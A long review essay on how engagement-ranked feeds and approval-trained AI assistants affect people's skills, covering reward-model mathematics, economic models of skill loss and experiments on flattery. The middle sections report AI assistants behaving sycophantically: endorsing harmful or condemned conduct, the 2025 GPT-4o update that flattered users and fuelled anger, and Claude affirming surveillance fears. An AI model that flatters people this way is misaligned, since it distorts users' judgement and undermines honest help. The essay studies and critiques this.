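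The short-video group responded to 47% of the cues and the long-video group to 62%, a difference of about half a standard deviation. With only four cues, that is roughly two remembered actions against two and a half. The groups did about equally well on the colour task. In a follow-up with one cue word instead of two, the scores were 51% and 60%, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhai and colleagues conclude that a single cue word protects people from the effect. They may be right, but the follow-up had 64 participants, compared with 106 in the main experiment, and a nine-point gap isn't clearly different from a fifteen-point gap. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance, and they excluded students who forgot the instruction completely.

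Ranking may have little to do with the result, because the two groups also watched videos of different lengths and differed in how freely they could switch between them. Zhai and colleagues describe two earlier experiments that suggest switching matters more. In one, people's memory for planned actions declined after they used TikTok, but not after they used Twitter or YouTube or rested. In the other, it declined only among people who could swipe to a new video as often as they liked. Twitter and YouTube also have recommender systems, so rapid switching is a more likely cause than ranking.

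*Swiping Disrupts Switching*, an experiment with 72 students, reports preliminary evidence that short videos also make people slower to prepare for a change of task. Both studies tested people soon after viewing, so they are evidence of a temporary after-effect, which tiredness also produces.

*Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention* (Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial, with 467 participants, that blocked internet access on phones for two weeks. ScienceBlog's *Two-Week Digital Detox Makes Brain Feel 10 Years Younger, Study Finds* likens the gain in attention to reversing a decade of ageing. But blocking all mobile internet also removes email, news and maps, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of feeds. Many participants also found the block hard to stick to. McCombs School of Business' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your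 Smartphone* reports that 57% installed the blocking app and only a quarter lasted the full two weeks. If attention does recover that fast, the phones had probably been distracting people rather than destroying their ability to concentrate.

### What people learn from a personalised feed

Giwon Bahg, Vladimir Sloutsky and Brandon Turner tested learning more directly, in an experiment that Dolan (2025) describes in *Personalization algorithms create an illusion of competence, study finds*. They asked people to learn categories of imaginary aliens, a subject nobody already knew. Each alien had six features, such as brightness and curvature, which participants revealed by clicking on grey boxes.

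Some participants saw random aliens, and others chose which categories to study. For the rest, a recommender modelled on those used by video platforms tracked which features they clicked and selected the aliens likely to get the most clicks. Afterwards, everyone sorted new aliens into categories and rated their confidence.

People with the personalised feed looked at fewer features than the other two groups. They also made more sorting errors than those who had seen a random assortment, and were often confident in their wrong answers, even about categories they had rarely or never seen. Dolan's account gives no effect sizes. Because the researchers controlled what each group saw, the results are evidence that the personalised feed caused these differences. However, they analysed only 200 of the 343 people they recruited, and uneven exclusions could have affected the comparison.

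The errors are not very surprising, since anyone who sees a narrow sample will do badly on a test of the whole range. The overconfidence is more worrying, because someone who mistakes Korean thrillers for the whole of Korean cinema has no reason to look for other Korean films. Real feeds may have a weaker effect than the experiment with aliens did, because people also hear about films from friends and critics, or a stronger one, because feeds run for years.

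There is much less evidence on how recommenders affect what users can do than there is for AI assistants. Researchers can give people an assistant for a task, take it away and test them on a similar task. People usually have no set task when they use a feed, so there is no obvious test to give them afterwards. The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues used random assignment and a real feed for seven weeks, but it mainly examined engagement, well-being and politics. The short-video experiments measured a mental ability, but after less than an hour of viewing. A trial could combine the two approaches by assigning people different rankings for several months and then testing, for example, how well they understood a subject they had been following.

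### Exploration and taste

People form their tastes partly by trying things they may not like. Ranking strongly affects what they try, as Chan and Saha (2025) found in *The Ranking Effect*. They showed 585 people a simulation of Reddit's feed of popular posts, with the same posts in random orders. Posts lower down got about 40% less engagement, although participants rarely gave rank as a reason for their choices. Rank did not change how relevant, trustworthy or good participants thought the posts were.

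Ranking can direct people's attention without changing their judgement, at least within one sitting. This makes it harder to infer tastes from behaviour, since a post that people skipped because it was low on the page looks in the data like a post they disliked. Unless engineers correct for position, the recommender will keep placing it low.

Ranking may also concentrate attention on fewer sources. *Counterfactual assessment* uses a model of how people retweet to estimate the effect of a chronological feed. Under such a feed, people would retweet less on average but spread their attention more evenly over accounts they already follow, instead of concentrating on those that similar users favour. This is a simulation, and the comparison is limited because the model's chronological feed shows people only accounts they have retweeted before, so it can't introduce them to unfamiliar accounts as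 recommenders routinely do.

In the audit by Milli and colleagues, engagement ranking showed people more tweets from political opponents than they asked for. It also favoured angry tweets, so the extra exposure may not have helped people understand their opponents.

People also narrow their own views and interests without help from an algorithm. *Recommender Systems and Algorithmic Hate* (Smith, Jayne and Burke, 2022) cites a model in which social influence alone polarises an online community, along with other studies in which personalisation alone is enough. A recommender's effect depends largely on what people would use otherwise. A music recommender might narrow the range of someone who used to browse a good record shop and widen it for someone who only knew what the radio played.

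A feed can also discourage curiosity, because sampling something makes the system more likely to recommend similar things. A reader in a bookshop, by contrast, can flick through a strange book without changing what is on the shelves next week. Smith and colleagues describe LGBTQ+ users of TikTok who were very careful about which videos they finished because they feared that watching the wrong one would lead the app to label them incorrectly.

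These studies show what people encounter and choose, which might be how taste, as an ability, starts to develop. None of them tested that ability, for example by checking whether listeners can hear what makes one recording better than another.

### Recommenders built for learning

Learning is the stated purpose of educational recommenders, so judging them by what people learn may be fairer than judging an entertainment feed that way. They suggest exercises, readings, videos and courses, and some also give feedback on a student's work. Askarbekuly and Luković (2024), in *Learning Outcomes, Assessment, and Evaluation in Educational Recommender Systems*, reviewed how researchers evaluate these systems, starting with 1,395 papers and keeping 28.

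Only 12 of the 28 systems optimised a measure of learning. The most common target was relevance, measured by user ratings. Some systems asked users for these ratings, and others inferred them from behaviour such as clicks. One team tested its educational recommender on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings.

Some of the learning measures were weak proxies. Eight papers used academic performance, and four estimated the probability that a student had mastered a concept. One of those four based its estimate on how many times the student had interacted with other learners. The review records simulated tests for two of the four systems and no evaluation for the other two.

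About a third of the papers assessed in some way whether students had achieved the intended learning outcomes. Only five used formal academic assessment such as tests or coursework, and most of these also compared groups of students. One of the five found that students' satisfaction and their ratings of their own learning did not necessarily match their academic performance.

Askarbekuly and Luković suggest that researchers may have borrowed their methods from entertainment and shopping, or assumed that relevant material engages students and that engaged students learn more. Earlier research partly supports this assumption, but it doesn't help a recommender choose between two equally engaging activities. A student who enjoys ten easy fraction problems may spend as long on them as on four hard ones and learn less. If Bjork is right about desirable difficulties, a recommender that follows students'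 ratings could systematically steer them away from the most useful practice.

The review covers journal articles from three databases. It leaves out conference papers, and computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, so it probably missed some better evaluations. It also has little on commercial learning apps, whose makers may run tests they don't publish.

Learning is difficult to measure, but universities already test it, so the studies that used formal assessment could mostly use a course's existing tests. Only four of the 28 papers dealt with informal learning, where people have no teacher or syllabus and may rely most on a recommender. Someone learning statistics from videos at home doesn't take an exam. The platform records which videos they finished and how they rated them, but not whether they can now spot a misleading graph.

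## User approval as the training signal for assistants

Developers of an assistant can ask people which of two answers they prefer instead of inferring it from clicks. This avoids one problem with measuring engagement, which also counts compulsive scrolling. But people usually choose as soon as they have read the answers, before either one has affected their lives.

### From comparisons to behaviour

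A reward model converts these choices into scores. The standard method is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952 for ranking things that people compare in pairs. Each response has a reward *r*, and

probability that people prefer A to B = exp(*r*(A)) / (exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B)))

The predicted odds in favour of A over B are exp(*r*(A) − *r*(B)) to 1, so they depend only on the difference between the two rewards. Developers adjust the reward model until its probabilities fit the choices people made.

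Suppose a student wants help with an equation, and raters prefer a full answer to a hint 75% of the time. The odds are then 3 to 1, so the reward gap is ln 3, or about 1.10.

The developers next train the assistant to earn high rewards. They also keep it close to the model they started from, because the reward model is less reliable on text unlike anything in its training data. The quantity they maximise is

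average reward − *λ* × KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the assistant's probabilities have moved from their starting values. The regularisation weight *λ* sets how much that movement costs. The maximum has an exact formula:

new probability of a response ∝ starting probability × exp(*r*/*λ*)

With *λ* = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of a full answer by exp(1.10/0.5), which is 9. An assistant that starts with even odds ends at 9 to 1, and hints fall from 50% of responses to 10%. As a check, if the hint's reward is set to zero, an even mix scores 0.55 on the objective, full answers alone score 0.75, and the 9-to-1 mix scores 0.80.

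| Regularisation weight (*λ*) | Odds of a full answer | Hints |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.7 to 1 | 37% |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 9 to 1 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 81 to 1 | 1% |

Raters chose the hint a quarter of the time, but the assistant gives it that often only when *λ* is 1. At lower weights, training exaggerates the majority's preference.

The example simplifies a good deal. A real assistant can write many other responses, including a hint with the answer underneath. The reward model's estimate of the gap may be wrong, training may stop short of the maximum, and developers combine people's preferences with other rewards. The result also depends on the starting odds. An assistant that began with four hints for every full answer would still give hints 31% of the time after training.

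The 75% figure could also reflect a disagreement among users. Perhaps three-quarters of the people who send this request just want the answer, while the rest are learning algebra and want the hint. If nothing in the request shows which group someone belongs to, training gives everyone the same 10% chance of a hint. Out of 100 people, 25 want a hint and only two or three of them get one. A student who adds "I have an exam next week" has sent a different request, and raters might prefer the hint for that one.

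### What a comparison leaves out

The reward in these formulas depends on the request and the response, and has no term for what the student can do next week. A conscientious rater may try to predict that when scoring a response, but nobody checks the prediction against what happens.

Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, call this problem alignment myopia, meaning a narrow focus on immediate preferences with too little attention to longer-term consequences. They compare AI's benefits and risks for thinking, relationships, emotions, and identity and agency. In each area, they argue, people notice the benefit at once and can express it in a rating, while any harm builds up slowly. Someone who has AI write an awkward message feels relieved straight away, but may get worse at writing such messages if they do this every time. They also point out that people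 need expertise to check an AI's work, and may lose that expertise by relying on the AI.

Denton and colleagues compare assistants to recommenders, whose developers moved from optimizing clicks to optimizing "long-term value" but mostly measured it by retention. Developers of assistants could make the same mistake by replacing ratings of single responses with monthly return visits.

The parallel with recommender feeds isn't exact, because people tell an assistant what they want. A student can ask for a hint, but few feeds let users ask for videos that are more educational and less gripping.

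Denton and colleagues write that the behaviours training encourages can make the risks worse but are "not the exclusive drivers" of them. That seems right, since a student who always asks for the full solution will get little practice from any helper who provides it, human or AI. The paper synthesises other people's research, so its case is only as strong as the studies it cites.

### The credit-assignment problem

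Developers could in principle reward an assistant for its users' exam results, but they would have to work out how much each of many earlier actions contributed to those results. Engineers call this the credit-assignment problem. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, argue that feedback becomes sparser and noisier over longer time horizons, so training follows whatever signal is plentiful. Approval is plentiful because users can rate every response within seconds.

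An invented example illustrates the size of the difficulty. Suppose a student asks 200 questions in a term, and each hint given instead of a full answer adds 0.05 marks to an exam out of 100. Marks vary between students with a standard deviation of 10. By a common rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)² people per group to have a good chance of detecting a difference, so detecting the effect of one hint would take 640,000 students per group. If raters prefer the full answer 75% of the time, about 30 comparisons would usually be enough to detect that preference.

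If the effects add up, though, 200 hints make a difference of ten marks, and a trial comparing an assistant that always gives hints with one that never does would need only about 16 students per group. So the problem is severe when scoring individual responses but much milder when comparing two whole assistants. Denton and colleagues note that long-term outcomes are hard to attribute because many other things influence people's lives, but randomly assigning students to the two assistants would deal with much of this difficulty.

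A trial of whole assistants still takes a full term, and developers rarely wait that long. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions five major updates to GPT-4o in about its first year in ChatGPT. OpenAI would probably have replaced the version the students used by the time their exam marks came in.

### Experiments on flattery

An assistant trained for approval can easily get it through sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising people more than the facts warrant. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On 3,027 requests for everyday advice, the models endorsed the user's action 48% more often than people did. They sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved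 badly and the community had decided that they had. They also endorsed the action in 47% of 6,560 statements about harmful conduct, such as forging a signature.

These rates count only the replies that clearly took a side. The typical model did so in about 29% of replies to the advice requests and 22% of replies to the harmful statements. The human rate on the Reddit posts was zero only because the researchers had picked posts that the community condemned. The models are from the GPT-4o generation, and current assistants may behave differently.

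The same paper reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans on how such replies affect people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma where most other people thought they were in the wrong, then read a reply that either backed them or disagreed. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their lives and discussed it for eight turns with an AI set up either to affirm what they had done or to question it.

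After the live chats, people who had talked to the affirming version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined dilemmas. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those the AI had disagreed with apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those it had flattered. Neither the warmth of the reply's tone nor telling people that it came from an AI significantly changed its effect on their judgement.

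Participants rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were about 13% more likely to come back with similar questions. If people act on that intention, developers who train on return visits instead of ratings will still reward flattery.

"Dependence" in the title refers to this stated intention to return, which is weaker than being unable to manage without the AI. The experiments also had no neutral group, because participants tended to read neutral replies as agreement, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people humbler. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, and some participants who felt more in the right may have been right. The imagined dilemmas are better evidence of distorted judgement because the researchers chose cases with a clear majority verdict.

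A single conversation shifted how people judged their own conduct, and that judgement is part of user capability. But the researchers tested only one judgement about one conflict, not whether people who talk to a flattering assistant for a year become worse at judging conflicts by themselves.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, and ChatGPT began to flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. By 27 April the company had noticed the problem and changed the model's instructions. On 28 April it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

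Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. It believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It writes that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses. In its first statement, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

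Before release, the update looked good in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' response. It has since promised to add such a test and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the other test results look good.

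This is the clearest public case of a developer giving users' approval more weight and getting a more sycophantic assistant. OpenAI changed several things at once and offered only an early assessment of the cause, so the case can't isolate the effect of user approval. It also counts against the idea that training with rewards always produces sycophancy, because OpenAI said the main reward signal had been limiting it.

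OpenAI caught the flattery within days because anyone could see it in ChatGPT's responses. A slow loss of users' abilities would not be visible there. If an update had made ChatGPT slightly more likely to solve students' equations for them, the responses would have looked excellent, and nobody would have had a reason to withdraw the update so quickly.

### Advice that people follow

People act on what assistants tell them. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues randomly assigned 2,302 people in Britain to different kinds of 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o (*People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2025). Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies.

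Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the advice, as did 59.5% of the control group, whose chatbot also tended to make suggestions. People did not follow risky advice noticeably less often than trivial advice. More than 60% followed advice even when it was highly consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming.

Their well-being was no better than that of the people who had chatted about hobbies. It was slightly lower straight after the conversation (by 0.09 on the study's combined scale), but the gap had gone by the follow-up (estimated difference −0.02, 95% interval −0.07 to 0.04). People in the two groups who followed the advice were about equally likely to say it had made them feel better.

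So people accepting advice, and even acting on it, is weak evidence that it does them good. But the trial by Luettgau and colleagues isn't evidence of harm, since a single 20-minute talk with a good careers adviser might not change anyone's well-being three weeks later either. Everyone in the trial talked to an AI, so it can't show how using one compares with using none, and participants themselves reported whether they had followed the advice. Luettgau and colleagues also filtered out harmful replies, a protection ordinary users could not count on. They did not measure ability, and someone might have learned how to ask for a pay rise without feeling any happier.

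Some effects appear only with repeated use. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had people talk to an AI in 20 sessions over a month. Those who discussed emotional issues ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. In a companion study with one conversation, the topic made no difference. The effect is tiny, and the researchers did not randomly assign people to the short or the long study, but comparing two responses cannot detect this kind of effect.

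In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to seek relationship advice from an AI every day for five days. One group's AI remembered earlier conversations, another group's had a profile based on a survey, and the third group's had no personal information. How close people felt to the AI, and how competent and useful they found it, changed over the five days mainly because of repeated exposure and less because of personalisation. However, all three groups used an AI, so the trial can isolate the effect of personalisation more firmly than the effect of exposure.

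### Approval in real conversations

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and their academic collaborators used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million ordinary Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026, *Who's in Charge?*). They looked for what they call disempowerment, in which people come to believe false things, make value judgements that are not their own, or act against their own values.

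Transcripts rarely show a person's values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for disempowerment. In severe cases, Claude told people they were right that they were under surveillance, made moral judgments about their partners, or wrote romantic messages that users appeared to send word for word. Severe cases were rare. The most common type, distorted beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. When moderate cases were included, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle but under 1% in those about software development.

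Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three types of disempowerment.

The pattern changed when the transcript contained signs that the harm had happened. When people had acted against their own values, often saying that they regretted a message Claude had written for them, the share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average. When they had adopted a false belief, the share was above average. Approval was lower only when people noticed the harm. They probably don't notice losing a skill either, at least until they need it.

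People choose whether to leave a rating, and each rating covers a whole conversation, so these results can't show that anyone preferred the disempowering reply to a better one. The results also come from one company's assistant.

Sharma and colleagues then tested a preference model, another name for a reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, had Claude generate 32 responses to each, and used the preference model to select the highest-scoring response from larger and larger samples. If the model had favoured disempowering replies, their share of the selected responses would have risen as the samples grew, but it barely changed in either direction.

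This result weakens the simplest version of the argument against preference training. Raw thumbs-up ratings favoured conversations with more potential for disempowerment, but a reward model built with broader aims neither favoured nor penalised them, so it provided little training signal for reducing that potential. The prompts were artificial, and an AI graded the responses inconsistently, which could have hidden a small effect.

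The study does not measure skills. Under its definition, losing a skill is disempowering only if people need that skill to see the world accurately, judge for themselves or act on their values. A sailor who gives up navigating by the stars because GPS is available has lost a skill but is not disempowered, since they still know where the ship is and can steer it where they want. User capability also includes skills that fall outside this definition, so a conversation could leave someone less capable without counting as disempowering.

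### Does approval lead to a loss of ability?

Training an assistant on user approval would make people less able only if they prefer responses that do more of the work, that work would have built or maintained a skill, and they do not get the practice elsewhere. None of the studies above tests this whole causal chain. Denton and colleagues cite experiments in which people did worse on their own after using AI, but those experiments compare having an assistant with not having one, so they do not isolate the effect of how developers trained it.

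The first link depends on what developers ask raters to judge. According to *AI Should Not Only Be Helpful. It Should Be Contingent* (Compton and Nagendran, 2026), developers commonly ask which response is more "helpful", "polite" or "empathetic", and give raters no incentive to consider its consequences. A developer could instead tell raters to pick the response that would teach the student more. The same formulas have no built-in bias towards full answers, so if 75% of raters then chose the hint, the odds would be 9 to 1 in the hint's favour and the assistant would give hints 90% of the time.

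Raters who try to reward teaching may still misjudge which responses help students learn. Students' own ratings of how much they have learned don't reliably match their test results, and a rater looking at a stranger's algebra problem knows even less about what that student learned. Raters could rate hints highly because they look like good teaching, even if they taught nothing. To correct for this, developers would have to test some students and use the results to choose better instructions for raters.

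Another remedy is Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow an explicit list of principles, so that training relies less on people's preferences. A principle can address long-term effects, for instance by telling the assistant to help students learn. Denton and colleagues object that these methods still generally judge one output at a time, so they can only guess at long-term effects, as human raters do. A principle also has little effect if nobody tests whether the model follows it. OpenAI's written guidelines already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update.

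There is a more specific argument that approval could reduce social skills. People learn how to apologise, joke or disagree partly from how others react. Compton and Nagendran argue that people learn from reactions only if the reactions are contingent, meaning that they vary with what the person does. Suppose half of someone's draft apologies are good. A frank friend praises 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, so an apology the friend praises has an 82% chance of being good. A flattering assistant praises 95% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones, so an apology it praises has a 51% chance of being good, barely above the 50% chance before the person asked.

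The numbers are invented, and Compton and Nagendran offer no data for their argument. The argument is plausible for a teenager who takes most personal problems to an assistant, but less so for an adult who asks about one apology and then delivers it to a real person, whose reaction will still depend on the apology. Compton and Nagendran accept that praise is often the right response, and they warn that an assistant trained to be frank could become too critical or misjudge the manners of another culture.

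Finally, many requests involve no skill that the user wants to learn. A tourist who asks for a translation of a parking notice needs to know whether the car is about to be towed, and a hint about the verb would be a nuisance. Here the response people approve of is also the one that serves them best, and a 9-to-1 preference for full answers is too low. A student of the language who photographs the same notice might be better off with the hint. The two requests can be worded identically, and then even a careful rating of the response cannot show whether the assistant should have given the translation or the hint.

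## Productivity now against skill later

An employer who buys an assistant can see the extra output within weeks, but a loss of skill among the staff may take years to show. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models this trade-off mathematically for one worker with one skill. In the model, either the worker or a manager decides how much of the job to hand to AI, knowing exactly how that will affect the skill.

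### Output, practice and patience

Let *u* be the share of the work handed to AI, from 0 to 1, and let *S* be the worker's skill, measured by what they would produce with no AI. Output per year is

output = (1 − *u*)*S* + (*α* + *βS* − *γu*)*u*

The first part is the work the person still does, and the rest is what AI adds. The number *α* is the part of AI's contribution that is the same whatever the user's skill. The part that depends on skill is *βS*, which is large when the result depends on the user's knowledge, as when a good lawyer can tell which paragraph of an AI draft would lose the case. The last term, *γu*, makes each further piece of delegated work less useful than the one before.

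Skill depends on practice:

change in *S* per year = *κ*[*S̄*(1 − *u*) − *S*]

Here *S̄* is full skill, the level a worker reaches by doing everything unaided. If someone hands over a fifth of the work, their skill moves towards 80% of *S̄* at a rate set by *κ*, which is the same for learning and forgetting.

The discount rate *δ* measures impatience. At *δ* = 0.1, output a year from now counts for about 10% less than output today, and a steady output of 1 unit a year is worth 10 units in total. Caosun and Aral describe this rate as the outlook of a worker planning a ten-year career.

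The best level of use balances the extra output now against the value of the skill that the worker will lose. When *β* = 1 it has a simple formula:

best *u* = [*α* − *κS̄*/(*κ* + *δ*)] / 2*γ*

This example sets *α*, *β*, *γ* and *S̄* to 1, *κ* to 0.3 and *δ* to 0.1. Output is then *S* + *u* − *u*². A small increase in use raises yearly output by 1 − 2*u* per unit of added use, but slows the growth of skill by 0.3 per unit. An extra unit of skill today is worth 1/(0.3 + 0.1) = 2.5, because the advantage fades at 0.3 a year and the future is discounted at 0.1. The loss from slower skill growth is therefore 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75. The gain equals this loss when 1 − 2*u* = 0.75, which gives *u* = 0.125.

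When a worker at full skill hands over that eighth of the job, output immediately rises from 1 to about 1.109. Skill then declines, and after five years it is about 0.90 and output is 1.012. Output falls below its original level after about 6.9 years and eventually settles at 0.984, with skill at 0.875.

The worker eventually produces less with AI than they did without it, but someone who foresaw this would still adopt AI. The early gains reach 11% a year, while the permanent loss is 1.6% a year and begins late. Discounted at 10%, the whole path is worth 10.16, compared with 10 for never using AI. Caosun and Aral call this outcome steady-state loss.

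The level of use a worker would choose depends heavily on impatience. A worker who looked forty years ahead (*δ* = 0.025) instead of ten would set use at only about 0.04. A new graduate and a colleague near retirement could reasonably want very different amounts of help from the same tool.

### Five kinds of deployment

Caosun and Aral sort deployments by how much AI use is optimal and whether the long-run result is better than having no AI. The table shows which values of *α* produce each kind of deployment in the worked case when nothing else changes.

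| Best use of AI | Long-run output | *α* in the worked case | Caosun and Aral's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unchanged | Below 0.75 | Plumbing |
| Partial | Lower than without AI | 0.75 to 1.25 | Entry-level financial analysis with AI drafts |
| Partial | Higher than without AI | 1.25 to 2.75 | Experienced doctors with diagnostic AI |
| Full | Lower than without AI | Does not arise | Customer service scripting |
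| Full | Higher than without AI | Above 2.75 | Data entry |

The fourth kind occurs when the benefit of further delegation barely falls as the worker delegates more. With *γ* = 0.15 and *α* = 1.1, delegating everything is optimal, but output settles at 0.95 once the worker has lost the skill.

A higher *β* makes a good long-run result more likely, because the skill that remains still raises output. The examples in the table are illustrative, since nobody has measured *α* or *β* for these jobs. However, Caosun and Aral used how much judgement an occupation requires as a rough proxy for *β*, and found that it separated experiments in which AI mainly helped weaker workers from those in which it mainly helped stronger ones. This supports dividing AI's contribution into two parts, but it does not test how skill changes over time.

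Output can be higher than without AI even when the worker has lost much of their skill. At *α* = 2, the best level of use is 0.625. Output then settles at 1.23, well above the old level, while skill settles at 0.375. An employer would be right to call this deployment a success, but if the system went down, the worker could produce little more than a third of their former output.

### The augmentation trap

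In the cases above, the person who chooses how much to use AI also bears the consequences. In many workplaces a manager makes that choice, either by giving direct orders or by setting targets that nobody could meet without delegating to AI. Caosun and Aral define the augmentation trap as a deployment that leaves the worker with a lower lifetime value, calculated at the worker's own discount rate, than they would have had without AI.

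One cause is a manager's shorter horizon. In the paper's example, with *α* = 0.8 and *β* = 1.3, a manager who expects to stay for about three years (*δ* = 0.33) sets use at 0.26, while a worker planning for ten years would choose 0.14. Under the manager's policy, the worker's skill settles at 0.75 instead of 0.86. With *γ* = 1, the worker's lifetime value is about 10.07, below the 10.25 the worker could have had but still above 10, so this is overuse but not yet the trap.

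Put the same manager in charge of the worked case, and the trap closes:

| Who sets the level | Use | Output at adoption | Long-run output | Long-run skill | Lifetime value to the worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Worker | 0.125 | 1.109 | 0.984 | 0.875 | 10.16 |
| Three-year manager | 0.262 | 1.193 | 0.931 | 0.738 | 9.97 |

In this case, the trap begins once use passes 0.25, which is twice the level the worker would choose. Under the manager's policy, output stays above its old level for about four and a half years, so a manager who moves on after three years would see only the gains. The worker loses 0.3% of lifetime value, which is small enough to miss easily even with perfect records.

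The trap can also arise when manager and worker are equally patient, because the worker may value skill for reasons the firm ignores. Skill lets people change employers, take on side projects or understand things for themselves. If the worker values each unit of skill at an extra *ω* a year beyond what it produces at work, then in the worked case the firm's choice of 0.125 leaves the worker worse off than with no AI once *ω* exceeds one-sixth. A programmer in a city full of software companies could easily value portable skill that much. A programmer in a town with a single employer has less reason to resist, because they have less to lose.

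Caosun and Aral also prove a result that favours AI adoption. Workers never fall into the trap if they choose their own level of AI use and know fully how it will affect their skill and what that skill is worth to them. This is because they could always have chosen no AI, so if they chose some, they must expect to be better off with it.

This is a good argument for letting workers decide and against treating every loss of skill as an injury. But it requires workers to know how fast their skill will fade, which hardly anyone does, and to have the self-control to stick to their plan. Workers also aren't fully free to choose if promotion depends on this quarter's output. Even when these conditions hold, the guarantee covers lifetime value but not ability, and the worker in the table who chose freely still lost an eighth of their skill.

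### When novices and experts part for good

The value of *β* also determines who uses AI most. If *β* is above 1, AI is most productive when skilled workers use it, so experts use it more. An expert who delegates too much loses skill, finds the tool less useful and goes back to practising, so workers with the same potential end up at the same skill level.

Below 1, the feedback reverses. Novices gain most from AI, so they delegate more, practise less, and then have more reason to delegate. Experts gain little, so they keep practising and stay expert. If this effect is strong enough, there is a threshold in starting skill. In Caosun and Aral's illustration, where full skill is 5, workers who start below about 1.67 end at zero and those who start above it reach 5. The tool narrows the output gap between juniors and seniors in its first month but later makes it permanent.

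The illustration has a problem, at least in the April 2026 version, which has since been revised. It sets *δ* at 0.1, but 1.67 is the threshold for a decision-maker who puts no value on future skill. A patient novice would not take the path to zero skill. With the illustration's other figures (*α* = 2.5, *β* = 0.3, *γ* = 1, *κ* = 0.1), a person with no skill who automates everything produces 1.5 a year, worth 15 in total. Practising without AI is worth 25, because skill eventually climbs towards 5. A manager looking only three years ahead would prefer automation, which is worth about 4.5 over that period, against 3.5 for practice.

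In this example, permanent divergence requires both a short-sighted decision-maker and a tool that replaces skill. The result is therefore less general than it appears, but it is still worrying because novices are the people least likely to set the terms of their own work. Caosun and Aral point out that law firms and hospitals rely on years of unassisted practice to produce their next experts. A firm that automates its juniors' work may later have mid-level vacancies that it can't fill from within.

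### How much depends on the assumptions

Using the same rate, *κ*, for both learning and forgetting makes recovery look fairly easy. In the worked case, a worker who gives up AI regains half the lost skill in about 2.3 years. If the relearning rate were 0.1 instead of 0.3, this would take nearly seven years. The initial loss of skill would not change, because a worker who starts at full skill is only forgetting.

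When skill fades more slowly, with *κ* = 0.1 throughout, the damage arrives later and the worker discounts it more, so the best level of use doubles to 0.25 and skill eventually falls to 0.75 instead of 0.875. In this model, a rational person is therefore most willing to give up the skills that fade most slowly, which are also the slowest to rebuild.

The model also has a fixed ceiling on skill. Without AI, the worker stays at 1 forever, but a real analyst might keep improving for twenty years, and the proper comparison would then be with that rising level of skill. The fixed ceiling could also overstate the loss, if working with AI shows people better methods than they would have found alone. At a use of 0.125, AI would have to raise the worker's ceiling by about 14% to make up for the lost practice.

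Another assumption is that tools do not improve. If *α* rises from 1 to 1.25 in the worked case, long-run output returns to 1, and if *α* rises further, the worker produces more than before. If AI progresses rapidly, the steady-state loss may never arrive, because a better tool could appear before the seven years are up. But better tools also raise the best level of use, so skill falls further as output recovers.

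*The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) extends the model to a firm with junior and senior staff, where AI takes over more tasks each year. Juniors can become seniors only by practising on the shrinking share of work that AI does not cover. In the baseline simulation, the firm loses no output until 2032, when it starts to run short of seniors. Output is down 1.5% by 2035 and 9% by 2050. The firm's capacity for work that AI can't do starts falling much earlier, and is down 41% by 2035 and 79% by 2050. These dates are not very reliable, because Catrinescu assumes the pace of adoption and has no measurement of how quickly AI absorbs expert knowledge. The order of events is more believable, with output falling only years after the firm has stopped training enough experts.

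The most important assumption is that using AI never builds skill. Caosun and Aral acknowledge that a programmer who delegates routine coding may lose fluency in the language but get better at designing systems or judging AI output. They show that, even without their particular equations, a small amount of AI use lowers long-run output whenever its direct gain is smaller than the output eventually lost as skill declines. But this more general result still assumes that use reduces skill.

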